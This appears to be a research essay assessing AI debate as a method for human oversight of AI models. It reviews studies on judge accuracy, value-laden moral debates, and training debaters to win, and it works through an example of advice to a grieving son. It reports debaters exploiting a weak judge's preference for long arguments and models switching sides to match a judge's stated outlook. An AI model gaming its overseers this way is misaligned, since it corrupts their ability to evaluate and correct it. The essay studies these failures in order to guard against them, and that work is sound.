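Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on their participants' backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges reached 78.5 per cent accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1 for people and 69.8 for GPT-4o without a persona. Every type of AI judge did better with a debate than with a single adviser. But the persona judges and the debaters were the same model, so their accuracy is weak evidence about how well a judge can oversee a model that knows more than it does.

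The 2026 study's title is too sweeping, since debate significantly helped GPT-5.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved, from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent, when the researchers instructed it to hold either a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, although chance could explain the drop. Three small open models also got worse. The larger models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate.

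Debate seems to help most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that earlier one- and two-turn debates hadn't significantly improved people's answers to questions about a story. In its own experiments, debates between humans did improve them. The judges couldn't read the story, but they could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. A rater who has skimmed a two-page message is in a slightly similar position.

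### Debates about moral questions

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debaters argue better for what they already believe. The study started with 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and asked four AI models each question five times. It treated each model's most common answer as that model's belief. It then reworded the questions and kept only the 145 that every model answered consistently.

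This procedure measures whether a model answers consistently, which is belief only in a weak sense. It also excluded the questions that models answered inconsistently, and debate may be most useful on those.

The models then debated one another before an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four won more often when defending their own measured belief. Carro and colleagues say this supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing which side the debater believed, it rated arguments against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant.

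A simpler explanation is that the judge agreed with the debaters to begin with. It chose the same side of a question about 85 per cent of the time, whoever was arguing. Suppose it shares a debater's belief on 80 per cent of questions and picks its own side 85 per cent of the time regardless of the arguments. The debater's chances of winning are then:

defending its belief: 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71

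opposing its belief: 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.29

That is a large advantage for a debater who argues no better than the opponent. The 80 per cent figure is invented, but models trained in similar ways probably share many moral views. The judge's consistency could also mean that one side usually had the better case, and we can't tell which explanation is right without an answer key.

When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's belief, the model often chose to defend the judge's side. Models rarely switched sides without such a description. So a developer who wants a debate to challenge a judge's views should assign the sides and not tell the debaters about the judge.

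AI debaters also use moral considerations differently from people. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI debates on 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions, classifying the arguments by ten broad values, such as security, tradition and care for others. Human debates drew on an average of 4.9 of these values and AI debates on 5.4 to 5.6, and AI debaters spread their appeals over more values within a single turn. When 120 university debaters compared the debates blind, human debates won 74 per cent of their match-ups on keeping a focused core of values, but the judges found the best AI debates slightly clearer about their values.

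Mentioning more values isn't necessarily a fault, and the study measured only what the debaters wrote, not whose values were right. But a debate in the style of Irving and colleagues is supposed to narrow to one point that the judge can settle. If debaters appeal to dignity, comfort, family duty and honesty in every turn, the judge may have as much to weigh as before.

### Winning without being right

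Researchers can use mathematics problems to test what happens when developers train debaters to win, because they can check the answers. Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash using rewards from a weaker judge. When the judge received only the model's solutions, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. With a critic trained to argue against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level for much longer. When trained on the correct answers instead, the model reached 77.3 per cent.

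In early experiments without a word limit, the critic came to write much longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain itself. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers take measures like this.

The same problem could easily go unnoticed with moral questions. If a debater learned that judges favour whoever mentions dignity, it would win more often, and there would be no answer key to check the verdicts against.

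A debater's skill can also affect the result more than the side it defends. In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3 won more than 70 per cent of its simultaneous debates, in which each pair of models argued both sides of each question. Using the same model for both debaters removes most of this imbalance, but it doesn't help if one side of a question is easier to argue attractively. For example, "Let him go in peace" sounds appealing whether or not it is good advice.

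### Measuring success without an answer key

A developer can still look for signs that a debate has worked, such as the judge's opinion settling. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for that opinion after each statement, since a verdict means little if the judge is still changing sides at the end. The developer can then repeat the debate with new judges or with the speaking order reversed. Order matters because the AI judge in the 2025 study favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings when debaters spoke in turn.

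Another test is to vary the debaters' skill. Suppose a stronger model argues for B in front of 100 judges and for A in front of 100 others, each time against a weaker model. If B wins 80 verdicts in the first group and 40 in the second, about 40 of every 100 verdicts depended on the debaters' skill. If B wins 66 and 62, the judges were mostly responding to something else, presumably the case itself.

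The developer should also ask the judges again later. Suppose 40 of 100 judges prefer B before the debate and 65 do immediately afterwards. If 62 still prefer B a week later, after rereading the case without the transcript, most of the change has lasted, but if only 43 do, most of it was temporary. Judges who still prefer B could then read the best argument they haven't seen and say whether they stand by their verdict and their reason for it.

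None of these tests would detect a prejudice that all the judges share, because a verdict based on it would stay the same with new judges, stronger opponents and a week's delay, and the judges would sincerely endorse it. Lasting agreement is evidence that a debate has found the judges' considered view, but anyone who distrusts the judges will want further evidence that the view is right.

Part of the task can have an answer key, though. A developer could write messages with an important detail that is easy to miss, such as the question about the phone, and count how often judges mention that detail with and without a debate. This measures whether debate helps people notice what matters, which is easier to check than whether they weigh it correctly.

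### The father's case, debated

Suppose two AI systems debate the answers to the man whose father is dying. The debater for A begins by arguing that the father has perhaps a week left, so the news would cause him grief he has no time to get over. The debater for B replies that, according to the message, the father keeps asking whether the phone has rung. He is already unhappy, and may think his son is staying away.

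The debater for A suggests that the man could end the waiting by passing on his brother's love. The debater for B objects that this would mean inventing a message from a dead man, and that answer A doesn't propose it. The debater for A then makes a better point, which is that the man has just lost his brother, and answer B gives him a list of hard questions when he may need permission to rest.

By now the judge has learned about the phone and seen one bad argument fail. The remaining question is whether this man needs comfort or help deciding, and two careful judges might answer it differently. If six of eight judges choose B, recording 0.75 for B would be more accurate than recording a win.

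A single critique could have told the judge about the phone in one sentence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared the two methods on programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

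In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the solution much less often once it had a critique to read. A rater who reads a fluent critique of answer B might also check the answer less often. Elasky and colleagues studied problems where one counterexample can settle the matter, so rebuttals might be more useful elsewhere, when a critic's point is true but one-sided. Rebuttals may also matter more in training, since Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round made up for using a weaker judge.

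The COVID-19 debates took people about 11 minutes each, so 1,000 hours of work would produce roughly 5,500 verdicts. The same hours would produce 60,000 quick verdicts at a minute each, or 40,000 if reading a short critique added half a minute to each one.

A lone critic may miss the phone or exaggerate its importance, and nobody will correct it. In a debate, the other side can reply, but both sides also have more room to wear the judge down, and nobody answers the side that speaks last.

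A sensible compromise would be to show raters two short critiques, one arguing for each answer, written independently and presented in random order. The critics could not respond to each other, but raters would see the best case for both answers with about a minute of extra reading. The developer could save full debates for pairs where the critiques contradict each other about something in the message, or where raters remain divided after reading them.
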